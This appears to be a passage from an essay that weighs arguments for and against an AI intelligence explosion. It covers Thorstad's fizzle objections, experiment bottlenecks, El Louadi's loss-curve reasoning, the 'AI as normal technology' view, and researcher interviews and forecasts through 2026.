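The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim requires growth to be fast and to stay fast, and he argues that its supporters have not justified these assumptions. On one curve from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A well-known 1960 model applied the same kind of growth to world population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

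Thorstad thinks so strong a claim needs equally strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck is enough to hold back a whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
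- Intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities behind it. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because the growth equation already includes it as β, and growth fizzles only if β is larger than λ. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 21.5 times in all, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Keeping that pace therefore took about 18 times as much research, or 4.2 doublings. Output doubled about five times for each doubling of research (21.5/4.2), far above the threshold of 1. This would imply acceleration if transistors could do the research themselves. They can't, and chips also need expensive factories, so the example doesn't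 show that AI will take off, but falling research productivity doesn't show that it will fizzle either.

The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure performance. The Elo scale for chess and Go is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon, published in 2025, is a good candidate, although task length is not the same as intelligence.

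Thorstad's best point is about the difference between local and sustained growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was slightly better at design than an average person but designed something vastly more advanced, a computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. The same objection applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers one company over about a year.

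Thorstad's argument makes no definite prediction for 2026. He allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A twofold speed-up is compatible with that, and a fourfold one might be too. Like the supporters of takeoff, he makes a claim about a stage of progress that nobody has reached. He can fairly ask them for better evidence, but the absence of an intelligence explosion so far does not support his own case.

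### Experiments as the bottleneck

A more definite version of the fizzle argument is that a million extra AI researchers can't run experiments without chips. If labour and experiments count equally and the number of experiments is fixed, research speeds up only with the square root of the labour, as in Cotra's calculation. This in effect halves λ, so the loop accelerates only if λ/β is above 2 instead of 1. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would then imply a fizzle.

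Supporters of takeoff can answer that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, labour and experiments both double and the threshold returns to 1. This answer depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in the largest models.

The strictest version of this view implies that AI labour should have added almost nothing by 2026. METR's findings count against that version if AI caused most of the acceleration METR measured. The findings fit a moderate version quite well, because Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress took roughly ten times the labour. Checking the work may be another bottleneck. The AI Forecast Ledger cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

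*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, makes a forecast that people can check in a few years. It accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but expects friction to keep the trend closer to a straight line than an exponential. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled is early evidence against this forecast, though one change of slope doesn't make an exponential. Believers in takeoff were also surprised, and the *AI 2027* forecasters called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They moved their dates earlier, and all of them now expect AI to replace the best human researchers sometime in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

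### The loss trend that could not have broken

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued that the record of AI progress showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi plotted loss from 2012 to 2025 and found "no break or acceleration indicative of autonomous self-improvement". The break in OpenAI's loss curve came less than three months later.

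The plotted line did not consist of measured losses. El Louadi took the growth of training compute, *C*, and converted it into loss, *L*, with a scaling law of the form

*L* = *kC*^(−α).

Taking logarithms gives log *L* = log *k* − α log *C*. If compute grows exponentially, log *C* rises linearly over time, so log *L* must fall linearly. The plot could show a break only if the growth rate of compute changed. If AI had doubled the rate at which people found better algorithms, the line would have looked the same.

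OpenAI's measured losses fell slowly from 2022 until February 2026, which supports the premise for the later years that El Louadi covered. The 2026 data refute the assumption that this trend would continue, but not the conclusion that an intelligence explosion is unsupported, because a backlog of delayed improvements could have caused the break in the trend.

But the conclusion never followed from the premise. Believers in takeoff and believers in a fizzle both expect no break before AI does much of the research, so the absence of a break favours neither. El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical, but that argument fails for the same reason. Anyone who accepted the reasoning in 2025 would now have to count OpenAI's curve as evidence for an explosion, which would also be a mistake.

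The paper's other evidence was that yearly gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach it. A 3.6-point rise from 88 percent removes 30 percent of the errors, slightly more than the 29 percent removed by a 16.1-point rise from 44 percent.

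El Louadi's more important premise was that gains in performance still depended entirely on resources that people controlled. If METR's assessment of AI's share in the speed-up at Anthropic is right, that premise was out of date within a year.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to take decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

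Much of what they expected has happened. In a conversation O'Reilly reported in late 2025, Narayanan pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan (2026) reported in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the accuracy of AI agents had risen dramatically over about two years, but their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy is useful if it succeeds every time on 70 percent of tasks, but often isn't if it fails unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time.

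Narayanan also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By that estimate, even fully automated coding would leave most of the job to people.

None of this conflicts with fast takeoff. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from May 2026, distinguishes faster model improvement from the models' effects on society, which also depend on adoption and other bottlenecks. Takeoff requires only that AI companies adopt their own models quickly, which they do, even if hospitals and courts take decades to catch up.

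Narayanan's statements about self-improvement have changed. In the 2025 conversation, he did not expect it to break the usual pattern of slow adoption. In July 2026 he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. That exempts a case his earlier statement had covered. He kept a narrower prediction, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. One of his reasons is that a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

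He also predicted in the talk that self-improvement would make AI faster and more efficient, because people can easily check such gains, but not more creative. He thought language models were nowhere close to the famous flashes of insight in science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. Four months later, an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The framework can accommodate this result because a computer can check a proof line by line, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI. But a proof that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Mathematicians could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any time since 1859, but they have never found one. The result shows that the most capable people can fail for generations at a task that is easy to verify, though it doesn't show that AI is creative in every field.

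In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won people over to their view, because one product should not change anyone's mind about the whole course of AI. They were fair to apply this standard to news that helped their side, and by the same standard one proof need not change their minds. Narayanan's team is running a better test. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem whose solution has not yet been published, and the people who solved it judge the results.

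### "The automated tasks were the easy ones"

When AI achieves something new, sceptics often say that it has automated only the easy tasks, by which they now usually mean tasks that are easy to check. There is good evidence for distinguishing these from tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI had become much better at huge software projects that were easy to verify and needed few new ideas. But its author took this as a reason to expect faster progress, and raised their estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30.

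The distinction is a useful auxiliary assumption if sceptics name the hard tasks in advance, because it then predicts that progress will slow once only those tasks are left. If they call a task easy only after AI has done it, the change is ad hoc₁.

Some sceptics have also moved the point at which their theory would fail. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. That may be true, but someone who accepts it can remain a sceptic even after a company automates all of its research, just as supporters of takeoff can keep raising the threshold at which they expect it to begin.

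The table puts the changes on each side through the five questions, as of early December 2026.

| Question | Gradualism (Christiano) | Growth will fizzle | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Superintelligence may arrive before world output has doubled in four years | Progress at Anthropic sped up as AI did more of the research | AI proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians since 1859 |
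| Change and date | Much earlier dates (by 2026), with the same mechanism | AI has done only the easy tasks; automating research is not sufficient (Reed, 2026) | None since the proof, but two conditions from July 2026 soften it: no discontinuity yet, and AI is better at what people can check |
| New prediction | None from the change itself | Progress slows when only hard-to-check work is left | Self-improvement brings speed and efficiency, not creativity |
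| Did rivals expect it? | Does not apply | Partly: supporters of takeoff also expect such work to take longer | No |
| Observed? | Does not apply, though two older predictions came true | Not yet | Not yet, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 points the other way |

### Evidence or background assumptions?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these questions in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The rest disagreed about how soon and how fast. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. In 11 of the interviews, compute came up as a possible limit.

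The interviews suggest that much of this disagreement comes from background assumptions. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had seen earlier objections fail and discussed self-improvement regularly at work. Each group also had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. Academics could point out that companies benefit from exaggerating what AI will do, and that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them.

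The participants' assumptions influenced their starting positions, but in 22 of the interviews they named observations that would mark progress or change their minds. One participant suggested looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is close to what Cotra later estimated for Anthropic. A doctoral student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas said a concrete milestone would be AI inventing a new training method and showing that it worked on a fairly large model. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this has happened.

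The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and relied on one person to identify the themes. The interviews also took place before the acceleration of 2026. Asking the same people again would show whether the sceptics had changed their views as their own milestones came closer.

A debate in November 2026 gives some idea of how far apart informed people now are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 50 percent. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects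 superintelligence. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
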